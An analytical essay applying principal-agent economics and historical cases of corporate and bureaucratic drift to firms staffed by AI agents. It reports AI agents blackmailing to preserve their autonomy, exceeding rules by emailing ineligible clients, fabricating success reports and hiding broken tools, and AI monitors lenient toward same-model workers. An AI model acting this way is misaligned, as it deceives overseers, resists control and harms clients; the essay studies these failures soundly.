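In January 1954, American cigarette companies promised in newspaper advertisements to put people's health above every other consideration. In 1963, the general counsel of one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private memorandum that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

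This was misuse rather than drift, because people chose it knowingly. It is still a fair test of the safeguards, which had to work against executives determined to keep a secret.

Some people inside resisted. At Philip Morris, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine. The company kept them from publishing and closed their laboratory in 1984. Brown & Williamson dismissed its head of research, Jeffrey Wigand, in 1993, and he later told his story in legal testimony and on national television. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the company, secretly copied thousands of pages of its documents, which reached Congress and the newspapers in 1994. None of these people changed their employers' policy from within, but they disclosed what they knew to outsiders.

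The remaining pressure on the tobacco companies came from outsiders. Epidemiologists had been linking smoking to lung cancer since 1950. From 1994, American states sued the companies for the cost of treating smokers, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had defrauded the public for decades, but they still sell cigarettes.

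An AI-run tobacco company would face the same epidemiologists, state lawyers and judges as a human-run one, but it would have no human insiders like DeNoble, Wigand or Williams. If an AI research agent found that nicotine was addictive, an AI manager could end the project immediately, and no former employee would be left to testify ten years later. The agent might refuse or raise the alarm, but the company could replace it with one that didn't. The company's records might be more complete than the tobacco industry's, but a court would have to know what to ask for, and the lawyers who sued the tobacco industry learned that partly from leaked documents.

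External checks would also have less time to work. Lung cancer takes decades to appear whether people or AIs run the company, but a firm that grows by copying its AI staff could reach every market long before epidemiologists had data on the harm.

Stross's example of road deaths is better evidence of drift than the cigarette example, because no one had to want the deaths or lie about them for the system to keep causing them. Human organizations can evidently depart from human aims without malice, and there is no obvious reason AI-run ones couldn't. But the record of human organizations is much weaker evidence that lawsuits and regulators would be enough to correct an AI-run firm, because with the cigarette companies those remedies relied on insiders who were willing to talk.

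## Principals, agents and what changes when the staff is AI

Jeffrey Wigand and Merrell Williams could expose the cigarette industry because they did not want what the companies paying them wanted. Economists usually treat this difference as a problem for the employer to manage. They call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent, and they ask how much of what the principal wanted will get done. Nearly all of this work is theory about people, so its results need rechecking when the agent is an AI system.

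Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, supplied much of the vocabulary. They began with Adam Smith's remark that directors who manage other people's money will not watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" that partners give their own. The resulting agency cost has three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour (called bonding), and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best.

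Suppose the founders of the hospital-bed company had hired a human manager. They pay an auditor $40,000 a year to check on her, and the manager pays $10,000 for insurance that covers them if she steals. Her choices still earn the company $100,000 less than the founders' own choices would have if they knew what she knows. The agency cost is the sum of the three, $150,000. If removing that $100,000 loss took another $120,000 of auditing, the founders would be better off accepting it. Sensible owners therefore accept some departure from their wishes, and this isn't drift as long as they know roughly what they are accepting.

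The loss persists because agents know things that principals don't. In hidden action (or moral hazard), the principal can't see what the agent does. For example, a technician who blames bad roads for a late repair may have taken the afternoon off. In hidden information (or adverse selection), the principal can't see what the agent is like or already knows. A job applicant, for example, knows better than the company whether she can repair a bed. A third difficulty is that both sides may know exactly what happened but be unable to prove it to a court (LaCroix, 2026, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*).

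### What a bonus can and cannot do

The textbook answer to hidden action is to pay for results. Suppose a technician chooses her effort e, and the company measures her output as e plus luck with variance v. It pays her a fixed wage plus a share b of the measured output. Effort costs her ce²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last. She stops where the cost of one more unit, ce, equals her reward for it, b, so her effort is b/c.

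At b = 1 she would keep everything she added and work the ideal amount, 1/c. But her pay would then rise and fall with luck, which she dislikes. If r measures her aversion to risk, the uncertainty is as bad for her as losing rb²v/2, and the company must add that much to her fixed wage or she will go elsewhere. The company does best by maximizing what her effort produces, minus the cost of the effort and the cost of the risk:

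b/c − b²/2c − rb²v/2

The best bonus rate is b = 1/(1 + rcv). For r = 2, c = 1 and v = 0.5, it is 0.5, so she works half the ideal amount. The arrangement creates a net value of 0.25 instead of 0.5, although nobody has cheated or shirked under the contract. Better measurement helps, because reducing v to 0.1 would raise the best rate to 0.83.

Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for this kind of work, gives a general rule in his lecture slides on the Nobel Prize (2018) website that pay should depend on anything that carries information about what the agent did, and on nothing else. He also mentions a cheaper scheme, punishing very rare failures very severely. In theory this comes close to the ideal, but it encourages agents to game it when the work continues over time.

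*Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes his move from narrow models of pay to models of employees with several tasks. In 1991 he and Paul Milgrom showed that a bonus can do harm when the principal can measure only some of the work, because paying for the measured part can draw effort away from the rest. Healthcare Economist applies the result to doctors, whose insurers can measure some aspects of quality but not others, such as bedside manner.

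The technician might spend ten hours a week on safety checks that prevent $1,000 worth of accidents, while an hour of repairs earns the company $30. On a flat wage she has no reason to skip the checks. If the company offers her a $5 bonus for each hour's worth of repairs, she can make an extra $50 a week by skipping the checks. The company then gains $300 in repairs but loses $1,000 in accidents, so the best bonus here is zero. In the bed company, the measured task was average satisfaction weighted by revenue, and the unmeasured task was looking after rural hospitals.

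### Formal and real authority

A bonus is also little help when the principal does not yet know which plan would be best. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this situation. It defines formal authority as the legal right to decide, which becomes nominal when somebody else has the real authority, as in the bed company.

In the model, a principal and an agent consider several projects that look identical at first, some of them disastrous. Each can spend time investigating, which gives the principal a probability E, and the agent a probability e, of learning what every project would yield. If the principal learns this, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposed. If only the agent knows, she approves his proposal, because it will probably benefit her and a blind choice could ruin her. If neither knows, they undertake no project.

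The agent therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e. If a board understands 2% of the decisions before it (E = 0.02) and its AI managers understand 95% (e = 0.95), the managers effectively make 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%, of the decisions. If the board works twice as hard and understands 4%, the managers' share falls only to 91%. The board would have to understand nearly half of all decisions to make as many as the managers.

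How much profit the board loses this way depends on how profitable the managers' favourite projects are. If these yield on average 90% of the profit that the board's own favourites would, the board still gets about 86% of the best possible result. If they yield 30%, it gets about 30%. The board approves just as many proposals in both cases, so an outsider can't judge from the number of approvals how well the managers are serving it.

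Approving everything is rational in this model only because Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's preferred project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. If a proposal could do real harm, an uninformed principal can refuse it until the agent shows that it is safe. The bed company's directors could have done this, but a board can refuse every proposal only for as long as the business can go without changes.

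Aghion and Tirole also find that principals check less when they oversee too many agents and when a decision is urgent. A principal who trusts the agent enough will approve an urgent proposal without looking at it. Some overload is desirable with human staff, because a boss with plenty of spare time would overrule her subordinates so often that they would stop looking for good ideas. An agent whose aims are far enough from the principal's will also withhold information that would make checking easier.

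### Supervisors who side with the workers

A principal who can't watch the agent can hire a supervisor to do it. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, asks how useful this is if the supervisor and the worker can help each other. In his example, an engineer inspects a sample of a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the owner. If the engineer and the worker can't exchange favours, a fixed salary is enough to get an honest report, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. The owner can then base the worker's pay on the report.

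If the worker and the engineer can trade favours, the worker will reward the engineer for a favourable report, and both can gain. In the extreme case, where the owner learns only that the pieces arrived, the engineer's reports are worthless and the owner should not hire him.

The favours are seldom money, which would be easy to prove. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and got a more peaceful workshop in return. People keep such unspoken bargains more easily when they expect to continue working together. Tirole therefore expects organizations to move supervisors around, bring in outside auditors and replace supervisors' judgment with impersonal rules. Much of his evidence is what he calls casual observation, but his account of why bureaucracies have so many rules is plausible.

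### An agent without a wage

An AI agent has no use for a salary and no savings to lose. The bonus formula works only if the agent wants the money, so it doesn't apply here. Setting r to zero, because the agent doesn't mind an uncertain income, would give a best rate of 1 and wrongly predict ideal effort. Bonding fails for a similar reason, although the company that supplies the agent could offer a guarantee instead.

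Aghion and Tirole's basic model fits an AI agent well because the agent in the model doesn't respond to money either. He earns a constant wage of zero and works only because he prefers some projects to others. The model's account of initiative may not apply to AI, though. Human subordinates show less initiative when their boss keeps overruling them, but an AI agent may work just as hard on the next task however often people reject its proposals. If so, the model implies that managers should watch AI staff more closely than human staff, because the only drawback of checking is the time it takes.

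Training shapes a model's behaviour much as pay shapes an employee's. Holmström and Milgrom's warning therefore applies to the score developers use in training, which may lead a model to neglect anything they can't measure. The model will carry a bad habit into every job until somebody retrains it, whereas an employee may drop one as soon as the company ends the bonus that caused it.

Employers also gain powers over AI agents that they never had over people. They can replace an agent overnight without notice or severance pay. They can also test it on a thousand difficult cases before giving it any work, then wipe its memory and run the same cases again with one detail changed. This testing should greatly reduce hidden information, provided that the agent behaves in the test as it would on the job.

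Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, doubt that these powers are enough. They consider systems where a supervising agent, which may itself be an AI, divides a task among others and combines their answers. Each subordinate sees material the supervisor doesn't. An AI supervisor can't simply read all of it, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose track of details in long texts. A human supervisor may find that checking the work takes longer than doing it. Even a complete record may mislead, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it produced its answer, and nobody can yet work out how it did so from its internal parameters.

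Rauba and colleagues' main example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its principal doesn't share. They argue that economists already have names for both of its forms. A system that misbehaves now and conceals it is a case of hidden action. A system that behaves well now to win trust it will abuse later is a case of hidden information, because it conceals what kind of agent it is. The distinction is useful because economists address hidden action with monitoring and rewards, and hidden information by screening agents before they get the job.

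The remedies are the weakest part of the paper. Rauba and colleagues ran no experiments, and they assume that AI agents rationally maximize something. They argue that this assumption is more natural for AI than for people because developers train and deploy language models to optimize objectives. But a system optimized through training doesn't necessarily pursue one stable goal itself when it works. They also leave open what a contract with a language model would be, though they suggest that deployment might count as one.

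The paper's own example has the same problem. A gold-mine owner can't see whether a miner works hard, which takes the miner 10 units of effort. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and the paper gives $100 as the smallest bonus for a find that will make him work hard. If his satisfaction is his pay in dollars minus his effort, $30 would be enough, because the additional one-third chance of earning it is worth $10. That slip is harmless, but it isn't clear what would serve as the bonus for a language model, and without an answer the owner of an AI-run mine can't use this remedy.

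LaCroix disagrees with them about where the conflict comes from. He argues that people bring their own values to a job, while an AI agent has only the objectives somebody programmed, so any conflict arises because nobody can specify an objective completely. This describes the bed company's pricing agents well, but it is harder to reconcile with the agents in Anthropic's simulated companies that resorted to blackmail to preserve their autonomy, since nobody had programmed that objective. LaCroix is more convincing when he argues that shared aims are not enough, because an agent that wants exactly what its principal wants can still do something she would have forbidden if one of them knows something the other doesn't.

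### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

An experiment at Anthropic's office put an AI supervisor over an AI worker in a real, though tiny, vending-machine business. In the first phase the shopkeeper, a version of Claude named Claudius, lost money, partly because it gave discounts far too freely. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs then gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, demanded reports, and announced that every financial decision needed its approval and nothing could sell at a margin below 50%.

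Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. Cash also refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to be lenient with customers, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop lost the full price on each of these, rather than only part of it as with a discount.

Cash's rule covered prices, and the generosity moved to refunds and credits, which the rule didn't cover, as Holmström and Milgrom might have predicted. Cash also sided with the worker, as Tirole's foremen did, but it needed no favours to do so. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic suspects that its training to be helpful made both behave like a friend who wants to be nice. They also missed the same things. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead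 until another employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts.

Tirole's first remedy, moving supervisors around, would have done nothing here. It works because a new supervisor owes the workers nothing, but a new copy of Cash would have been just as indulgent. A manager built on a different model might have done better, though Anthropic didn't try one. Impersonal rules did help. Anthropic made Claudius follow a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before quoting them, and concluded that "bureaucracy matters".

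The shop did start to make money. But Anthropic had upgraded the models and added new tools in the same period, and it had no second shop without a manager for comparison, so nobody can say how much Cash contributed. Anthropic thinks the profits may have come in spite of Cash. Clearer instructions later fixed some of its faults, including a habit of chatting with Claudius all night about "eternal transcendence". The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be stricter.

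### The East India Company

Human owners have also had to rely on agents they couldn't watch, sometimes on an enormous scale. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. By the eighteenth century it had twenty-four directors in London and most of its staff in Asia. A letter took about six months by sailing ship, so the council in Calcutta could rarely expect an answer within a year and often acted before one arrived.

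The Company paid its staff badly. A junior clerk in the early eighteenth century earned £5 a year and made his living mainly by trading on his own account. The Company allowed private trade between Asian ports but reserved some goods and routes for itself, and many of its staff ignored these limits. In terms of the bonus formula, the directors could measure effort so poorly that they hardly tried to reward it. Instead they let staff keep all the profit from their private trade, which took time away from the Company's business.

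The Company's council at Madras sent Robert Clive to recover Calcutta from the ruler of Bengal. In 1757 Clive conspired with one of the ruler's generals, won the battle of Plassey and put the general on the throne. Nobody in London had ordered this. The new ruler gave Clive about £234,000. Eight years later the Company acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which gave a trading firm control over the revenues of a population larger than Britain's.

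This was only partly drift. The directors repeatedly told their servants to avoid wars of conquest, which were expensive, but kept the territory and the taxes when a war was profitable.

Parliament got its chance in 1772, when the Company nearly ran out of money and asked the government for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 created the post of governor-general in Bengal, barred him and his council from trading or accepting gifts, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about India's revenues and government. The India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control in London that could overrule the directors, and it forbade the governor-general to start a war without approval from Britain, except in defence. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, raised salaries and stopped tax collectors from trading.

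Even then, Richard Wellesley conquered large parts of India as governor-general before London recalled him in 1805. Parliament ended the Company's trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858, after a great rebellion and 101 years after Plassey. Parliament had its chance to intervene because the Company needed cash, but an AI-run firm that stays profitable may never need a loan.

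### Distance measured in decisions

The six months a letter spent at sea mattered because of how much the Calcutta council could do before a reply came. Messages reach an AI agent almost at once, but the agent can do a great deal while a person is reading. If the council met twice a week, it held about a hundred meetings in the year that an exchange of letters took. An AI agent that makes one decision a minute makes 120 in the two hours a manager might take to reply, which is more than the number of meetings the council held in that year. It makes about 130,000 between a board's quarterly meetings.

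The comparison understates how much harm the Company's servants could do, because a single vote in Calcutta could start a war, while a single price rarely matters much. But the bed company went wrong through small decisions that were each harmless on their own. And a manager who faces a queue of urgent proposals will tend to approve them unread, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

The owner of an AI-run firm can make its agents stop before any decision that would be hard to reverse, which nobody in London could do with the East India Company's staff in Calcutta. The risk is that a rival acts first. Or she can have an AI monitor check the agents' work at the speed they do it, as Anthropic does on its internal platform. Parliament similarly set up a governor-general in Bengal, close enough to the Company's staff to control them, but then had to find a way to control Wellesley, a later holder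 of the post. The owner likewise has to control the monitor. If it runs on the same model as the agents, it may be as lenient with them as Seymour Cash, the AI manager in Anthropic's shop experiment, was with Claudius, the AI shopkeeper.

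## Orders passed down and reports passed up

The East India Company's directors wrote to Calcutta themselves when they wanted something done there. In most large organizations, an order instead travels down a delegation chain, in which each manager passes part of a task to a subordinate, who may pass it on again. Even if everyone in the chain is only slightly careless, part of the order can get lost on the way down, and the reports sent back up can leave out some of what happened.

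### How much of an order survives

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used the loss of intent as orders pass down a hierarchy to explain why firms don't keep growing. In his model, each level carries out a fixed fraction of what the level above intended. If that fraction is 0.95, 74% of the original intention (0.95⁶) remains after six handoffs, and if it is 0.90, 53% remains.

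If every manager in a firm has five subordinates, six handoffs from the chief executive reach 5⁶, or 15,625, front-line workers. If each handoff preserves 90% of her intentions, these workers achieve as much of what she wants as about 8,300 workers who followed her intentions perfectly. One more level would multiply the workforce by five but the useful work by only 4.5, so each unit of useful work would cost 11% more in front-line wages. This cost rises with every level added, so at some size the firm does better to stop growing.

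AI managers might need fewer levels. If each could supervise 125 agents, two handoffs would reach the same 15,625 workers and keep 81% of the intention. A manager with 125 subordinates will probably check each of them less, but the flatter firm would still keep more of the intention than the taller one if every handoff preserved more than 73%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to chains of AI agents. If each handoff loses 3%, five of them lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. Both the 3% and Williamson's fractions here are illustrative.

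The formula overstates the loss when everybody can consult the original order. The founders of the hospital-bed company could have written "serve small rural hospitals at a modest profit" at the top of every agent's instructions. A scheduling agent might still misread the sentence, but it would not inherit the misreadings of five managers above it. Checking against the original order partway down also helps. If each level preserves 90% of the intention, a check halfway down that restores it in full leaves 73% at the bottom instead of 53%. Numerical targets also tend to be passed down more accurately than guidance about how to behave, but this did not help the rural hospitals, because the target in their case was the revenue-weighted average.

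Orders are distorted more when every level of management makes the same mistake. Suppose the founders want 60% of repair visits to go to rural hospitals, and each of six managers in the chain gets the figure wrong by five percentage points. If they err in random directions, their mistakes partly cancel and the final figure will typically be about 12 points off. If all six run on the same model and err in favour of city hospitals, the final figure will be 30 points off, and rural hospitals will get half the visits the founders intended. An estimate of how much of an order survives each level could therefore be much too optimistic for a firm whose managers are copies if it comes from human firms, where people make different mistakes.

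Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what AI agents lose when they hand over lessons instead of orders. The experiment used 56 small simulated worlds with hidden rules, such as a machine whose lamps show how to set its dials. Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain left its successor a note of at most 300 characters, which is long enough to state all the rules. All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained.

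The notes give a rough measure of Williamson's fraction. When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol contained a correct fact, the next note still had it 89% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 87%. At 89%, about half the facts would survive six handoffs if no later agent rediscovered any. Later agents did add some facts, so the chain kept improving, but more slowly than the agent working alone.

Liu then let each writer read the full record of earlier rounds, while keeping the 300-character limit. On the ten worlds where each model had lost most, this recovered 82% of the loss for Astra and 70% for Sol, but only 40% for a weaker model. Instructions to record evidence or keep a ledger of confirmed rules made little difference. Most of the damage to the two stronger models came from summarizing summaries, which a company can avoid by keeping the original documents and making its agents read them.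 The worlds were artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to an office. Handoffs between agents can also weaken commands by turning a firm requirement into a caveat, as Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*.

### Agents that wander from their instructions

Even without a handoff, an agent may depart from its instructions during a long task. Researchers call this goal drift. The term describes a single agent rather than a whole organization, but an organization full of such agents would find it hard to keep to its goals.

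Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of investments at a fictional firm, Apex Capital, and told them either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they held. The models then received emails and news stories arguing for the opposite goal, but no order to change. A drift score, from 0 for none to 1 for the most possible, compared each model's purchases with those it made without this pressure. Models told simply to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding a reminder that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced the drift considerably.

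In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit first and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters. In most of the failures, an agent bought the right new stocks but didn't sell the old ones.

Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. Inserting a long stretch of meaningless text between the instructions and the decisions produced little drift, so distance alone did not explain it. Filling the record with the agent's own meaningless replies produced much more. Agents seem to continue patterns in their past behaviour, although most of the correlations used to support this explanation were not statistically significant.

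Newer models resist this kind of pressure well. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, every model except the old GPT-4o mini stuck to its goal for 30 quarters. But the researchers then made the newer models take over partway through from a GPT-4o mini that had drifted, and showed them its record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests.

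The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered completely. Agents there had instructions to put insured patients first but faced pressure to treat the sickest first, so many people would have preferred an agent that drifted.

A firm that replaces a bad AI manager with a better one may therefore keep the bad manager's habits, because the new one reads the old one's files. This is in tension with Liu's advice to hand over the full record, but the two results are compatible if the successor gets the record as evidence of what happened and the goal separately, in the owner's own words. Menon and colleagues found that stating the goal more explicitly helped some models, GPT-5 mini most of all, but not all.

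Sometimes an agent drifts because training has given it values of its own. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 twelve programming jobs in a row, under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. They planted comments in the code with arguments against the rule, and used a program to check each finished job for violations over ten runs.

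By the ninth job, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule favouring speed in every run. It kept to the rule when the rule favoured security and the comments in the code favoured speed. The other two models hardly ever broke the speed rule, but Grok Code Fast 1 abandoned a rule protecting privacy when it met comments about lost accuracy. Anyone able to write a comment in the code could therefore overrule the owner's decision by appealing to a value that outweighed the rule in the model's behaviour. Copies of the model would all break rules in the same direction, which is the case Williamson's formula handles worst. The rules were somewhat contrived, though, and a security engineer might approve of what GPT-5 mini did.

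*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) describes a situation closer to ordinary office work. An agent running on a DeepSeek model was assigned to email clients a quarterly update for a simulated 38-person asset management firm in Hong Kong. Only 14 of the 415 records in the database belonged to current clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to marketing. A manager sent six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, but never gave permission to break a rule.

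The agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs when its instructions omitted the three conditions. In the largest of those runs, it reached 220 recipients. When the instructions included the conditions, it emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. The figure of 2 of 15 in the study's abstract comes from a gentler version with three messages. Even with the conditions included, the agent searched for ineligible people in every run, though it usually did not email them.

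Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance, and the main comparison used one model in one invented firm, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. Nobody had told the agent in the 13 runs its purpose, so it could not have forgotten it. In the scenario, only a compliance officer knew the rules, which were unwritten, so the largest loss came at the first handoff, from a person to an agent. Each email was also correct when read alone, so a manager reviewing the messages would have needed to know who received them to find anything wrong.

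### Why subordinates shade their reports

Even honest reports to the top of a large organization leave most things out. If each of six levels passes on half of what it hears, the top receives one sixty-fourth of what the bottom knew, and someone at each level chooses what to leave out.

Gordon Tullock, an economist and former American diplomat, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that people rise in a hierarchy by pleasing their superiors. A subordinate who wants promotion will therefore pass on welcome news and soften the rest, and his boss will do the same when reporting to his own superiors.

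Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains why subordinates shade their reports toward the boss's opinion even when the boss sincerely wants the truth. Suppose a technician's tests suggest that 30% of a new type of pump will fail, while her supervisor privately expects 10%. He can judge her work only by comparing her answer with his own impression. If her bonus depends on that comparison and she has guessed what he thinks, she does best to report something like 15%. He takes this as independent support for his view, although much of her answer is based on it. The company could get a franker answer by removing the bonus, but then she would have less reason to run the tests.

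China's Great Leap Forward is an extreme example of officials inflating their reports. In 1958 the Communist Party moved farmers into communes and demanded record harvests, and local officials competed to announce them. That August the *People's Daily* reported a rice yield in Macheng county equal to about 277 tonnes per hectare, around forty times today's Chinese average. The government put the year's grain harvest at 375 million tonnes. It cut the figure to 250 million in 1959, and the accepted figure is now about 200 million.

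The state based its grain quotas on the exaggerated reports. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, yet the state took roughly 67 million, or 40% of it, compared with about 25% two years earlier. It also exported some 4 million tonnes. Most estimates of deaths in the famine that followed lie between 15 and 45 million. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had written to Mao Zedong about the exaggeration. Mao removed him and began a campaign against others who shared Peng's views, after which few officials would risk reporting a shortage.

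American officers in Vietnam faced milder pressure. The army had no front line to push forward, so it measured progress largely by counting enemy dead. An officer had about six months in command and needed good numbers for his next promotion. In Operation Speedy Express, between December 1968 and May 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta. It captured 748 weapons, or about one for every fifteen reported kills. The army's inspector general later estimated that the operation had caused between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed other generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61% of those who replied said that units often inflated the count.

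The body count probably did more harm than an ordinary lie, because soldiers could raise it by killing civilians. But the army also counted captured weapons, which officers found harder to inflate, and anyone who compared the two counts could see that something was wrong. China's leaders had fewer figures to check reports against once local statisticians had to support the boasts.

### AI agents that report success

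The journalist Evan Ratliff had the same problem on a small scale at HurumoAI, a start-up he staffed almost entirely with AI agents. According to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the chief technology officer, an agent named Ash, gave him a detailed report that the app's mobile performance was up 40%, though nobody had done any development work. Kyle, the agent who was Ratliff's co-chief executive, falsely claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment.

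Ratliff estimated that 10% of what the agents told him was "completely made up". The figure is only his impression, but even that rate would make reports unreliable in a longer chain. If a tenth of reports are false and the inventions are independent, a summary based on seven reports will more likely than not include at least one false report. The agents also stored their inventions in memory and later recalled them as fact. With firm structure, the same agents produced a working prototype of the app within three months. But Ratliff found that being the only human executive made more work for him, because he had to keep checking what was real.

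In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents report success when they have failed. They gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible because of a problem in the environment, such as a broken tool or a missing document. They counted an agent as deceptive if its final report suggested success but the record of its work showed failure, whether or not it intended to deceive.

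When the file-reading tool was broken, the models failed to mention it in 62.5% of cases on average and answered as if they had read the file. GPT-4.1 did best at 27.5%, and Kimi K2 worst at 97.5%. When the task was to download and analyse a document that did not exist, the models wrote a fake one and presented it as the download 45% of the time. Some of the fakes were medical records. GPT-5 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, so the exact rankings may be somewhat unreliable.

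Small changes to the instructions greatly affected how often models concealed failures. Many instructions required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When that requirement was removed, the share of failures that DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus left out of its reports fell from 87.5% to 47.5%. A clerk might likewise not report that a file wouldn't open if the form had no space to say so. Explicit instructions not to guess and to report any problem reduced concealment in three models from 64–83% to 25–50%.

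An agent can fail to report a problem without making a false claim. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a lead agent that sent another to find growth figures on the World Bank's website. The site's rules for automated visitors blocked the second agent, which never mentioned this, so the lead agent kept repeating the same request. Agents also commonly get counts wrong. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, coding agents that could often collect 50 valid items succeeded in only three of nine attempts when the task called for 100. Cai, Zhu and colleagues recommend that an outside program confirm the total before the agent may stop.

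### Fear, ambition and training

A Chinese official who reported his harvest honestly in 1959 risked his post and possibly his life. Fear is a less obvious explanation for an AI agent's false reports. The blackmail in Anthropic's simulated companies suggests that fear may be relevant, but the agents that hid a broken tool in Guo and colleagues' tests faced no threat, and nobody had pressed them to succeed.

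Ambition has a closer counterpart in model training. An officer inflates a count because he expects a promotion. In training, the score replaces the promotion, and if the grader sees only the final answer, a confident invention can score higher than an honest admission of failure. This works even if the model doesn't want anything. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete more than answers based on evidence. They add that error messages give the agent only a weak signal and carry no penalty. Both suggestions are plausible, but Guo and colleagues didn't train any models to test them.

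Prendergast's yes-man probably has the closest counterpart in AI. When people grade a model's answers against their own opinions, the model learns to agree with them, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy.

The remedy is different for AI models, though. A leader who wants honest reports from frightened officials has to convince them that honesty is safe, and Mao destroyed any such belief by removing one minister. A developer can reward a model in training for admitting failure, and can change every copy at once. OpenAI had taken specific steps against deception in GPT-5, but the results in Guo and colleagues' tests were uneven. The model always reported that the document did not exist, but when its file-reading tool was broken, it hid the failure in 62.5% of cases, the same as the average for all 11 models.

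## Goals that arise in groups of AI agents

When an AI agent hides a failure from its manager, the developer can retrain that agent. It is less clear what to retrain when a group of agents pursues a goal that no member would pursue alone. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have worked out what it would mean for a group to have goals of its own.

List and Pettit start from a definition of an agent that covers people, machines and organizations. As *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarizes List's version, an agent has some representation of how things are, some motivation towards how they should be, and the ability to act on both. The standard is low. List and Pettit's own example is a simple robot, and *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that many AI systems seem to qualify immediately.

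An organization that meets the definition is a group agent. The usual example is a corporation, which keeps accounts, adopts plans and changes them when the accounts show they are failing. Some philosophers object that a corporation only behaves as if it had intentions, and that only its members really have them. This dispute matters little for predicting what the corporation will do.

### How a group can decide what its members reject

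List and Pettit use a voting puzzle to argue that a group's views can differ from those of its members. Suppose three AI managers at the hospital-bed company must decide whether to close a rural depot. The company closes a depot only if the depot loses money (p) and another depot could take over its repairs (q).

| | p: it loses money | q: another depot could take over | p and q: close it |
|---|---|---|---|
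| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". If the company goes by the vote on "p and q", the depot stays open even though its records show that both conditions for closing it are met. If the company goes by the votes on the two conditions, it closes the depot against the judgment of two of the three managers. If there were three conditions and each manager doubted a different one, going by the votes on the conditions would close a depot that all three managers wanted to keep.

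Courts have the same difficulty. In Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only that it used inadmissible evidence, another finds only that it used a forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

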